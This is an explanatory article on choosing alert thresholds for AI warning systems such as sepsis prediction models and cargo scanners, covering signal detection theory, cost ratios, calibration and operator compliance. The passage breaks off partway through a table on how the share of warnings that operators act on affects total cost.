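# Setting Warning Thresholds for AI Advice When Both False Alarms and Misses Can Kill

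## The four outcomes of a warning and what a threshold changes

A warning system monitors something, such as a patient, an engine or a stretch of airspace, and alerts people when it detects signs of danger. Many of these systems now use an AI model that takes in data about a case and produces a score, which is higher the more the case resembles a dangerous one. The people who receive the advice mostly face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to treat a patient or wait, so someone has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the system issues a warning. With a lower threshold, the system catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. Where a missed danger or a false alarm can kill, no threshold is safe, and whoever sets it has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept.

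Hospital alerts for sepsis show how this works. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each health system chooses its own threshold. By Epic's count, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, pass on, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, checked that version against 31,951 stays in three hospitals in the Boston area, with the threshold at 25. Sepsis developed in 1,049 of the stays. The model was running silently at the time, so no clinician saw a warning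 and the results describe the model alone. Their published rates imply these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 650 hits | about 3,830 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 399 misses | about 27,070 correct silences |

An event is an occurrence of the dangerous condition. A hit is an event that triggers a warning, and a miss is an event that does not. A false alarm is a warning without an event, and a correct silence is the absence of both. The hit rate, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of events that trigger a warning, here 62%. The false-alarm rate is the share of *non-events* that trigger one, here 12.4%. This rate is easily confused with the share of *warnings* that are false, which was about 85% in Boston.

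These counts are less solid than they look because they depend on how alerts are counted and how an event is defined. Tuttle and colleagues counted each stay once, by its highest score. Counting hour by hour, as staff would have met the alerts, raises the number of false alerts for every true one from 6 to 24. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock point out in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that real dangers often lack clear boundaries. US rules define a conflict between two aircraft by fixed distances, yet a controller may treat planes 8 nautical miles apart as urgent in busy airspace and ignore a 6-mile gap in level cruise. In the Boston study, the definition of sepsis required that a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would therefore be counted as not having sepsis, and the true number of misses may be higher than 399.

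### Two overlapping distributions

Errors happen because safe and dangerous cases can produce the same score. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A threshold of 10 misses no glaucoma but flags most healthy eyes, while a threshold just above 40 flags no healthy eyes but misses most of the glaucoma. CREATE (2022), a homeland-security research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the same overlap in algorithms that select airline passengers for extra screening.

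Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast-cancer screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated probability of cancer is above 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2% using the same mammograms, they might find 95 of the cancers but flag 50 of the healthy women.

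The quality that stays fixed while the threshold moves is discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations, and it comes straight from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) compares two imaginary people in a test of memory for faces. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%; the other has 98% and 50%. Their d′ is 2.0 in both cases, so their memories are equally good, but the second person is readier to answer yes. As a result, on a test with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first gets 84% of the answers right and the second only 74%. The same formula gives d′ values of 1.7 and 1.6 for the two cancer thresholds,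 so nearly all of the difference between their results comes from where the threshold is set.

(The formula assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, note that many real data sets are lopsided in a way this simple version does not predict. Researchers often turn instead to the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for a system no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.)

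Changing the threshold moves a system along its ROC curve. To reduce both misses and false alarms, a developer has to improve the curve itself, which takes better data or a better model. Epic did this with the second version of its sepsis model. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four US health systems, setting each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of the new version's warnings were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. The new version therefore caught the same share of cases with fewer false alarms, which changing the old version's threshold could not have achieved.

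This way of thinking, called signal detection theory, grew out of psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, and military electronics. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner, working in psychophysics, proposed that a person lifting the same weight twice feels a slightly different heaviness each time because the nervous system is noisy. Ashby and Wenger trace the vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms to the Second World War and to military decisions such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. Researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group combined the two fields in the early 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector there, and Spike Tanner applied it to human perception. The equations apply equally to a person, a machine or the two working together,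 so they can be used for AI unchanged.

### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

To judge how likely a patient is to have sepsis, a nurse needs the base rate as well as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is present. It was 3.3% in the Boston study, and many dangers are far rarer.

Suppose a system has a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, both much better than the sepsis model's. If the event it warns about occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, there will be 100 events in 100,000 cases. The system will catch 95 of them and miss 5. It will also raise false alarms on 5% of the other 99,900 cases, which is 4,995, so 95 of its 5,090 warnings will be true.

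The probability that an event is present, given a warning, is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Here it is 95/5,090, or about 1.9%. The probability that no event is present, given silence, is the negative predictive value, or NPV, and it is 94,905/94,910, or about 99.995%. In general, with hit rate H, false-alarm rate F and base rate p:

PPV = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

NPV = (1 − F)(1 − p) / [(1 − F)(1 − p) + (1 − H)p]

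A warning raises the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54, so it is quite informative even though the PPV is only 1.9%. The NPV makes the system look better than it is, because even a system that never warned of anything would have an NPV of 99.9%. The drop in the chance of danger when the working system gives no warning, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, is a fairer comparison.

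A stricter threshold could raise the PPV, but it would also cause many more misses. The system in this example has a d′ of about 3.3. On the normal-curve model, raising the threshold until half of all warnings were true would lower the hit rate to about 50%. False alarms would fall from 4,995 to about 50, and misses would rise from 5 to about 50.

This arithmetic explains why the people who build warning systems often disagree with the people who use them. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), an article for managers of US defence and homeland-security programmes, describes an imaginary cargo scanner that checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner catches 90 of the 100 and raises 500 false alarms. The developers are pleased with the 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate. The operators open 590 boxes, find nothing in 500 of them, and conclude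 that the scanner raises too many false alarms. Both groups are right, but they measure different things. Developers know which test items contain a threat, so they measure how often the scanner classifies threats and harmless items correctly. Operators know only that the alarm has gone off, so they judge the scanner by how often an alarm turns out to be real.

A system's PPV can be much lower in the field than in testing. Hit and false-alarm rates do not depend on the base rate as long as the cases are similar, so a developer can properly measure them on a test set where half the items are threats. On that test set, a system with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a PPV of 95%. In the field, where the event occurs once in 1,000 cases, the same rates give a PPV of 1.9%.

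Cazares proposes a second, more expensive test for the items that the first scanner flags. In the example, the second test clears 480 of the 500 harmless boxes but misses 2 of the 90 threats, so the PPV of the pair is 81% and total misses rise from 10 to 12. The second test adds new evidence about the doubtful items, which raises d′ from about 2.9 for the first scanner alone to about 4.1 for the pair. The numbers are invented, and a real second test would help less if the same harmless objects set off both machines.

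### What the two errors cost

Whether a PPV of 2% is excellent or intolerable depends on what happens after a warning and what happens without one.

In many systems, a miss can kill, while a false alarm only wastes effort. If the cargo scanner misses a bomb, an aircraft can be brought down, but if it gives a false alarm, someone opens a box. Sepsis alerts are mostly similar. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A false alarm usually takes some of a nurse's or doctor's time, and sometimes leads to a patient getting unnecessary antibiotics. When a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm, a low threshold can be reasonable even if the PPV is poor.

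Other systems reverse the pattern, and a false alarm itself kills. Suppose software recommends people as targets for military strikes, in a setting where those it flags pose no near-term threat. If it flags a civilian and the attackers act on that, the civilian dies, whereas missing a real combatant loses the attackers an opportunity that may come again. The threshold should therefore be much higher for this software.

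The hardest pattern is the one in which both errors can kill. Swets and colleagues include "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" in their list of diagnostic questions. The crew may die if it holds its fire against an attacker, but firing on an airliner kills everyone aboard. No threshold is safe against both errors, because moving it to reduce the risk of one increases the risk of the other. Signal detection theory has a formula for calculating the best threshold from the costs and the base rate, but the formula doesn't determine those costs.

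The pattern depends on the action that follows the warning as much as on the danger. If a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to look again, a false alarm does little harm. If the same alert automatically orders drugs and fluids, a false alarm does more harm, even though the model and its scores have not changed. Swets and colleagues also note that a system can have two or three thresholds, each triggering a stronger action than the one before.

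### Compliance, reliance and later deaths

Even a false alarm that does no harm on the day can contribute to a death later, because it changes how people treat the next warning. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is taking no precautions while the system is silent. Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A compliant pilot acts when the light comes on, and a reliant pilot does not check for ice while it is off. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that, in theory, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value (PPV) and reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV).

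If that is right, people are likely to ignore a system whose warnings are 98% false. Cazares collects press reports of what can follow. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Somebody had switched off the audible alarm on the ship's radar-warning system because its frequent beeping bothered him, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared. That same year an Amtrak train collided near Baltimore, killing 15 people, and investigators found tape wrapped around a warning whistle in the locomotive cab. In 2006 controllers at Los Angeles airport turned off an audible alert after a false alarm, and two days later a departing turboprop narrowly missed a regional jet.

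These three anecdotes do not support the point equally well. The train crews reportedly muffled the whistle because the noise annoyed them, which could happen even with an alarm that was always accurate. The Los Angeles case has the clearest link between a false alarm and a silenced warning, but nobody died in it. None of the three shows how often people disable alarms and no harm follows.

Still, the mechanism matters for the threshold. In the example of an event that occurs once in 1,000 cases, 95 of every 100 events trigger a warning. If staff act on only half of the 5,090 warnings, about 48 of those events get a response. Under the normal-curve model, raising the threshold until the hit rate drops to 80% cuts the number of warnings to about 800 and raises the PPV to 10%. If staff then act on four warnings in five, 64 events get a response. The compliance figures are invented, and the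 calculation assumes that nobody notices an ignored event by other means. But if compliance does rise that steeply with the PPV, the higher threshold leaves fewer events untreated even though the system misses more of them.

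## Theory: deriving the threshold from the costs of each error

Once someone has put numbers on the harm done by a miss and by a false alarm, the best threshold follows from a few lines of algebra. The rule is to warn in each case where the expected harm of warning is lower than the expected harm of staying silent.

Take one patient at one moment, and let q be the probability that the event is present, given the patient's score. If the system warns, the result is a hit with probability q and a false alarm with probability 1 − q. If it stays silent, the result is a miss with probability q and a correct silence with probability 1 − q. Each outcome has some cost, so warning is the cheaper choice when

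q × cost(hit) + (1 − q) × cost(false alarm) < q × cost(miss) + (1 − q) × cost(correct silence)

Now write C_M for cost(miss) − cost(hit), the extra harm from missing an event instead of catching it. Write C_FA for cost(false alarm) − cost(correct silence), the extra harm from warning when nothing is wrong. Collecting terms, the system should warn when

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

Dividing top and bottom by C_FA turns the right-hand side into 1/(1 + cost ratio), where the cost ratio is C_M/C_FA. If the two errors are equally bad, the system should warn when the probability is above 50%. If a miss is 9 times as bad, it should warn above 10%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, above 1%.

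The subtractions are easy to forget, and omitting them can change the threshold substantially. Suppose that 30% of patients with some infection die without early treatment, and 20% die even with it. A miss then adds 0.10 expected deaths, because the other 0.20 would have happened even with early treatment. Suppose also that the treatment kills 1 in 1,000 of the people who don't need it. The threshold should be 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Counting the full 30% as the harm from a miss would give a threshold of 0.33% and lead to treating far too many healthy people. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the rule in the same net form, subtracting the value of the correct response on each side.

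The rule has a second form for scores that are not probabilities. The likelihood ratio of a score is how much more often that score turns up among events than among non-events. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, so the system should warn when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (C_FA/C_M)

where p is the base rate. Swets and colleagues trace this formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and point out that β* is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. The two forms are the same rule. In the first, the base rate is already inside q, so anyone who lowers a probability threshold because the event is common counts the base rate twice. In the second, the base rate has to go into the threshold, and a threshold that suits one population will be wrong for another.

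Early HIV blood tests show how wrong a fixed threshold can be. Manufacturers set the thresholds for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false alarm then meant further HIV tests for a healthy person rather than a discarded pint of blood. The base rate also varied, from about 30 infections per 100,000 low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that if misses and false alarms had been equally harmful in every group, the optimal threshold, β*, would have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

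### A worked example

Suppose a system has a d′ of 2, which is respectable, and the event is present in 1% of cases. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, reproduce a list of published values that includes 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.6 to 1.8 for cervical cancer tests and 2.0 for a prostate cancer blood test. They add that values of 3 or more are rare.

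If scores are normally distributed around 0 for safe cases and around 2 for dangerous ones, both with standard deviation 1, the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x − 2). The best threshold is therefore x = 1 + ½ ln β*. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, β* is 99 × 1/99 = 1 and the threshold is x = 1, midway between the two means. Raising or lowering the cost ratio about tenfold gives the other two rows.

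| Cost ratio | Warn when probability exceeds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | Misses per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9.2% | 44% | 1.6% | 22% | 560 | 1,560 |
| 99 | 1.0% | 84% | 16% | 5% | 159 | 15,700 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 98% | 56% | 1.7% | 16 | 55,600 |

All three rows describe the same system, each at the threshold that minimizes total harm for its cost ratio. In the middle row, the system misses one event in six and 95% of its warnings are false, but any other threshold would do more total harm at that cost ratio.

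The PPV and the probability threshold are different numbers, and a committee could easily confuse them. The PPV of 5% is an average over all warnings, including the near-certain ones, whereas a warning that only just reaches the threshold has a 1% chance of being true. So if the members want at least 1 warning in 20 to be real, and someone sets the system to warn above 5%, the threshold will be much stricter than they intended. Lowering the threshold from the middle row's value to the bottom row's catches 143 more events but raises about 39,900 more false alarms, or roughly 280 for each extra event. That is well worth it if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, but clearly not if it is 99 times as bad.

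(The derivation assumes that people respond to every warning and take no precautions without one, which real users do not do.)

### Where the cost ratio comes from

Even when only one error threatens lives, someone has to compare the harm of each error to set the threshold. A technician who misses a crack in an aircraft wing endangers everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a plane out of service and costs money. Swets and colleagues observe that this seems to call for a low threshold, but that cracks are so rare that even a moderately strict one produces an unworkable number of false alarms. In their extreme example, from luggage screening, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that a plastic-explosives detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found. Such a detector is worth running only if missing a bomb is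 more than 5 million times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true if a false alarm means a few seconds with a second scanner.

When both errors can kill, the natural starting point is to count the expected deaths from each. In the infection example, a miss caused an expected 0.10 deaths and a false alarm 0.001, so the ratio was 100. If the treatment killed 1 in 100 of the healthy people who received it instead of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would fall to 10 and the threshold would rise from 1% to 9%. For the system in the table, this would lower the share of events the hospital should catch from 84% to 44%. The harm of treating healthy people therefore deserves as much study as the benefit of treating ill people. The harm is often harder to measure because deaths from unnecessary treatment are rare and easily attributed to something else.

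Counting deaths does not settle whose deaths count for how much. In the earlier case of the warship and the approaching aircraft, suppose that holding fire against an attacker costs 50 lives on average and firing on an airliner costs 250. Counting every life equally, the crew should fire only if the probability of an attack exceeds 250/300, or 83%. A navy that weighted its own sailors five times as heavily as foreign civilians would fire at 50%. The formula works equally well with either set of weights, so the choice between them has to come from law and ethics. (The figures are invented, and they assume that firing always saves the ship.)

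Another approach is to work backwards from thresholds that people already use. Every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone intended it. The breast-cancer thresholds of 5% and 2% discussed earlier imply that missing a cancer is 19 and 49 times as bad, respectively, as following up a healthy woman. The Boston sepsis figures imply a ratio of about 16 under the normal-curve model. A hospital could ask its doctors whether they think 16 needless alerts are as bad as one missed case of sepsis.

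Scurich and colleagues make this point about American airport security, where officials use a risk score to decide which passengers get quicker screening. They argue that the existing process contains a hidden trade-off between delaying harmless passengers and letting risky ones through, and that this trade-off may neither make flying as safe as possible nor be acceptable to everyone affected. They consider what trade-off is tolerable a subjective value judgement, which the theory combines with the base rate and the accuracy of the score. They had no access to the real scores, so their analysis illustrates a method and does not measure the trade-off that the officials' thresholds imply.

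Past choices are a poor guide to the costs of each error if nobody made them carefully. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical currents. Their false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%, so one could infer almost any cost ratio from them. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, used aircraft flaws and HIV testing to argue that many important fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. Eight years later he and his colleagues still knew of no systematic use of reasoned thresholds in testing metal structures, although commercial weather forecasters had been using the formula for more than 25 years.

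### When nobody is sure of the ratio

Suppose the experts agree only that a miss is somewhere between 9.9 and 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and think the two ends are equally likely. The expected-cost rule uses the average cost of a miss and the average cost of a false alarm, so its result depends on which cost is uncertain. In either case, the result differs from the one given by a middle ratio such as 99.

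If the experts know how much harm a false alarm does but are unsure about a miss, the average miss is about 504 times as bad as a false alarm. For the system in the table, the best threshold then has a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 43%. If they know how much harm a miss does but are unsure about a false alarm, a miss is only about 20 times as bad as the average false alarm, and the best threshold has a hit rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Both groups would describe their uncertainty about the ratio of the two harms in the same words, so a panel that sets thresholds should estimate each harm separately and write both estimates down.

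Getting the ratio wrong can more than double the total harm. If the hospital sets its threshold for a ratio of 99 and the true ratio is 9.9, the harm is about 2.4 times what it would have been with the right threshold, and greater than with no warning system at all. If the true ratio is 999, the harm is again about 2.4 times the minimum, and warning about every patient would have done less harm.

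Scurich and colleagues found that the better a system discriminates, the more a badly chosen threshold raises its expected cost. They calculated the expected cost per passenger in the simplest case, where both errors are equally costly and the base rate is 50%. With a d′ of 0.5, the expected cost is 0.40 at the best threshold and 0.50 at the worst, a difference of only 0.10. With a d′ of 3, it is 0.07 at the best threshold and still 0.50 at the worst, a difference of 0.43.

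A useful check is to calculate the threshold at both ends of the plausible range of cost ratios and count the cases between the two thresholds. For the system in the table, the advice on cases with a probability between 0.1% and 9.2%, about 55% of all cases, depends on which ratio is right. Narrowing the range of cost ratios might help those patients more than a modest improvement in the model.

### Capping false alarms instead

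Many designers avoid the cost ratio by fixing the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, then choosing the threshold that catches the most events within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. It is attractive when the limit comes from outside, for example because a response team can handle only so many calls. Swets and colleagues list it as a reasonable goal when people can state that some false-alarm rate is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

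A cap on the false alarm rate still implies a cost ratio, which changes with the base rate. With a d′ of 2, a 5% cap gives a hit rate of 64%. This threshold is optimal if a miss is 27 times as bad as a false alarm when the event is present in 1% of cases, or 275 times as bad when it is present in 0.1%. A designer who keeps the cap fixed as the event becomes ten times rarer is therefore unintentionally treating a miss as about ten times worse relative to a false alarm.

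A low percentage cap on false alarms can also still allow a lot of them. In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) built a system that uses roof microphones to detect vehicles approaching from behind a blind corner and warn the driver before they come into view. They set the threshold by capping the false-alarm rate, measured over short windows of sound. Caps of 1%, 2% and 5% led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. The counts are this high because the system processes sound in steps of a tenth of a second, or 36,000 steps an hour. At the 2% cap, the system caught 88% of the hidden approaches, on average 1.7 seconds before the vehicle appeared. But the same cap produced a false alarm about every 34 seconds of hazard-free driving, which might well lead a driver to stop listening to the warnings.

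The hourly figures rest on very little data. The test recordings contained only about six minutes (0.103 hours) without a hazard, so a single alarm counts as 9.7 per hour. The three figures correspond to about 6, 11 and 27 alarms, and Xu and Sankar give a 95% interval of 19 to 214 per hour for the middle one. The recordings also came from five blind junctions with the car standing still. When the car was moving, the 2% rule caught only 29% of the approaches. The experiment is better evidence for the arithmetic of caps than for how often such a device would sound on an ordinary drive. Xu and Sankar suggest that designers set the limit in false alarms per hour.

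Designers can instead cap the miss rate, but a stricter cap produces more false alarms. Scurich and colleagues calculated this tradeoff for the airport score. (They call a passenger judged low-risk a "positive", so their false positive is a miss in the terms used here, a risky passenger who is let through.) With a d′ of 2, letting through at most 10% of risky passengers means giving about 23% of harmless ones the full screening. Lowering the cap to 1% raises that share to 62%. With a d′ of 1, the figures are about 60% and 90%.

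### Build the costs into training, or add them afterwards?

So far we have used the costs only at the end, to set a threshold on a finished score. Machine-learning engineers often use them earlier, during training. The model makes predictions about cases with known answers, a loss function scores how bad each prediction is, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems sensible to make the pneumonia cases count 99 times as much in the loss.

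Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on chest X-rays and found that it made the predictions worse. They trained a neural network in two ways. In one, the loss function gave pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. In the other, they trained the same network with an ordinary loss function that ignored the costs, and then adjusted its predictions with a formula. For a simple yes-or-no choice, the adjustment turns a probability q into

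99q / (99q + 1 − q)

An adjusted value of 0.5 corresponds to a q of 1%, so warning above 0.5 on the adjusted scale is the same as applying the threshold rule with a cost ratio of 99. They then judged both versions by the weighted loss, which the weighted training was designed to minimise. The version trained without weights had the lower loss at every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and in all five runs, by 7% on average.

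Their explanation is that a model in training has to do two things. It has to learn features in the X-ray that separate sick patients from healthy ones, and it has to choose an output based on what it has learned. The weights give the right incentive for choosing, but they weaken the incentive to learn because they push nearly all the outputs towards "pneumonia". Suppose the model could learn a feature that raised its estimate for some patient from 10% to 50%. Without weights, the output would rise from 0.10 to 0.50, and the loss would fall a great deal if the patient was sick. With the weights, the best output rises only from 0.92 to 0.99, so the loss improves little and training does little to find the feature. In the extreme case where only pneumonia cases count, the model can minimize the loss by outputting "pneumonia" for every patient, without learning any features.

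The final decisions improved less than the loss did. For pneumonia, a measure of the classifications' usefulness rose by about 6%. For an enlarged heart and for infiltration (a hazy patch on the lung), the average of this measure did not change. In a second test on everyday photographs, the loss on the class given extra weight fell by 15% to 27%, but usefulness rose by less than 1%. Many improvements in a probability don't move it across the threshold, so the yes-or-no decision stays the same.

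The experiments were also limited to two image-recognition tasks, mostly with a single 99-to-1 weighting. Autor and colleagues treat the network "as if" it performed two steps, learning and choosing, but do not claim that it does. In their theory, weights strengthen the incentive to learn at very extreme probabilities, so weighted training could still perform better where the early learning is easy. They did not cover settings where decisions come in sequence or where the cases change after deployment. Costs still matter, because a model that was neither trained with weights nor adjusted afterwards did worse than the weighted one.

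Still, the advice fits other evidence. Engineers sometimes handle rare events by duplicating the rare cases in the training data, inventing similar ones or discarding common ones until the two classes are equal in number. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None made the models better at separating patients with the outcome from those without it; the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.002 to 0.01. All three made the predicted probabilities less accurate. If a hospital wants to catch more events, lowering the threshold on a well-calibrated model is simpler.

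Keeping the costs out of training also lets a hospital change the threshold without training a new model. It can make the change the same day if its treatment becomes safer, or if the cost of a false alarm differs between wards.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

Adding the costs afterwards works only if the model is calibrated. For example, when it gives a probability of 10%, the event should be present in about 10% of those cases. The threshold rule compares the model's probability with a fixed number, so if the probability is wrong, the system warns about the wrong cases.

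*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from screening for osteoarthritis. A miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. One group of patients has a 40% chance of having the disease, so the system should flag them, which cuts the expected cost by 17% compared with a threshold of 50%. But an overconfident model, one that pushes its probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, gives this group a 23% chance. That is below the threshold, so the whole benefit of choosing the threshold by cost is lost. The model still ranks patients in the right order, so its ROC curve would not reveal the problem.

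Training without weights helps a model output true probabilities, because ordinary loss functions are lowest when it does. Rebalancing the data makes those probabilities less accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of models built from many decision trees, found that discarding common cases from the data raised the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186. Weighting the classes raised it only to 0.058, so the damage that Autor and colleagues found in a neural network need not show up as poor calibration in every kind of model. The same study found that refitting the scores to observed outcomes after training corrected the poor calibration. Xu and Sankar applied such a correction to their driving system, and its average gap fell from 0.167 to 0.034.

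A change in the base rate also spoils calibration, but this is simple to correct if the new rate is known. Flores and colleagues multiply the model's odds by the new base-rate odds and divide by the old ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on data in which half the cases are events, and a hospital uses it where 1% are. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data but about 1 to 11 in the hospital, which is a probability of around 8%. The correction assumes that events look the same in both places, so it will not be enough if the hospital's patients arrive earlier in their illness, with milder signs.

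Flores and colleagues also show that calibration does not have to be perfect everywhere. If the cost ratio and base rate are fixed, scores only need to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true probabilities. If the base rate could lie anywhere in a range, the model has to be accurate across the corresponding band of scores.

For dangers where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, that band lies close to zero, and average measures of calibration are of little use there. An average gap of 0.034 is small next to a threshold of 50%, but it is more than three times a threshold of 1%. Checking the low scores directly takes a lot of data. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 cases that the model scored at about 1% and finds 10 events, as predicted. Allowing for chance, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That makes the right threshold as uncertain as not knowing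 whether a miss is 50 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

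## Theory: the best threshold when a person decides what to do

The formulas in the previous section treat every warning as if it led straight to action. In practice, a nurse, pilot or controller considers the warning along with whatever else they know about the case, then decides what to do. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed the machine and the person monitoring it as one detection system, with examples from automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods calculated that this threshold does not give the best results for the pair, and that designers could do much better by taking the operator's workload into account.

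In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) use a smoke alarm to illustrate the problem. If the alarm is so sensitive that people start to ignore it, they are at greater risk than they would be with a less sensitive one.

What a designer should minimise, then, is the cost of the joint errors, meaning the misses and false responses that the person and the system make together. If H is the machine's hit rate, the joint hit rate is

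H × (share of events acted on after a warning) + (1 − H) × (share of events acted on after silence)

The joint rate of false responses has the same form, with the machine's false-alarm rate F in place of H and non-events in place of events. The second term matters because a person can sometimes catch an event that the machine missed.

### The ideal operator

Imagine an operator who knows the base rate, the costs and the machine's error rates, and who combines them perfectly with their own evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out what this person would do. Without the machine, the operator would act when the likelihood ratio of their own evidence exceeded β*, the threshold from the previous section. With the machine, they need two criteria:

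after a warning: β* × F/H

after silence: β* × (1 − F)/(1 − H)

With a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 99, the system at its best threshold warns in 84% of events and 16% of non-events. A warning therefore multiplies the odds of an event by 5.3, raising the probability to 5%, and silence divides the odds by 5.3, lowering the probability to 0.2%. At this cost ratio, acting is the better choice when the probability is above 1%. The operator should therefore act on a warning unless their own evidence against an event is stronger than 5.3 to 1. After silence, they should act only if their own evidence favours an event by more than 5.3 to 1.

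Meyer and Kuchar point out that the gap between the two criteria depends only on how informative the machine is. Changing the base rate or how harmful each kind of error is multiplies both criteria by the same factor, and the operator's own skill affects neither. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reviews experiments in which people generally shifted their criteria in the right direction but not far enough.

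Even an operator who uses the advice perfectly adds little to a much better machine. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that if the operator and the machine each have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2 and the operator 1, the pair reaches only 2.06. An operator who trusts such a machine too little can easily lose more than that 0.06, and the pair then does worse than the machine would alone. Trusting a poor machine too much can make the pair do worse than the operator would alone.

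The threshold that is best for the machine alone can be wrong even when the operator is ideal. Suppose a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and the operator has independent evidence with a d′ of 2, as good as the machine's. That threshold produces warnings in 98% of events and 56% of non-events. By Meyer and Kuchar's formulas, the pair's errors do as much harm as about 5,200 false alarms per 10,000 cases. Raising the threshold until the machine warns in 93% of events and 31% of non-events reduces this to about 4,800. The machine misses more events, but the operator catches 84% of those, and each warning is stronger evidence than before. The reduction is only 8%, but the effect becomes much larger when people stop acting on warnings.

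### When people ignore some of the warnings

The next example uses the same system and the same cost ratio of 999, but the operators now have no evidence of their own. They do nothing while the system is silent, and they act on some share of its warnings. For illustration, we assume that this share drops from 90% to 60% to 20% as the PPV drops from 22% to 5% to 1.7%. An ignored true warning counts as a miss, and an ignored false alarm does no harm.

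| Machine's hit rate | PPV | Warnings acted on | Joint hit rate | Cost if people acted on every warning | Cost at this compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 22% | 90% | 40% | 56,000 | 60,000 |
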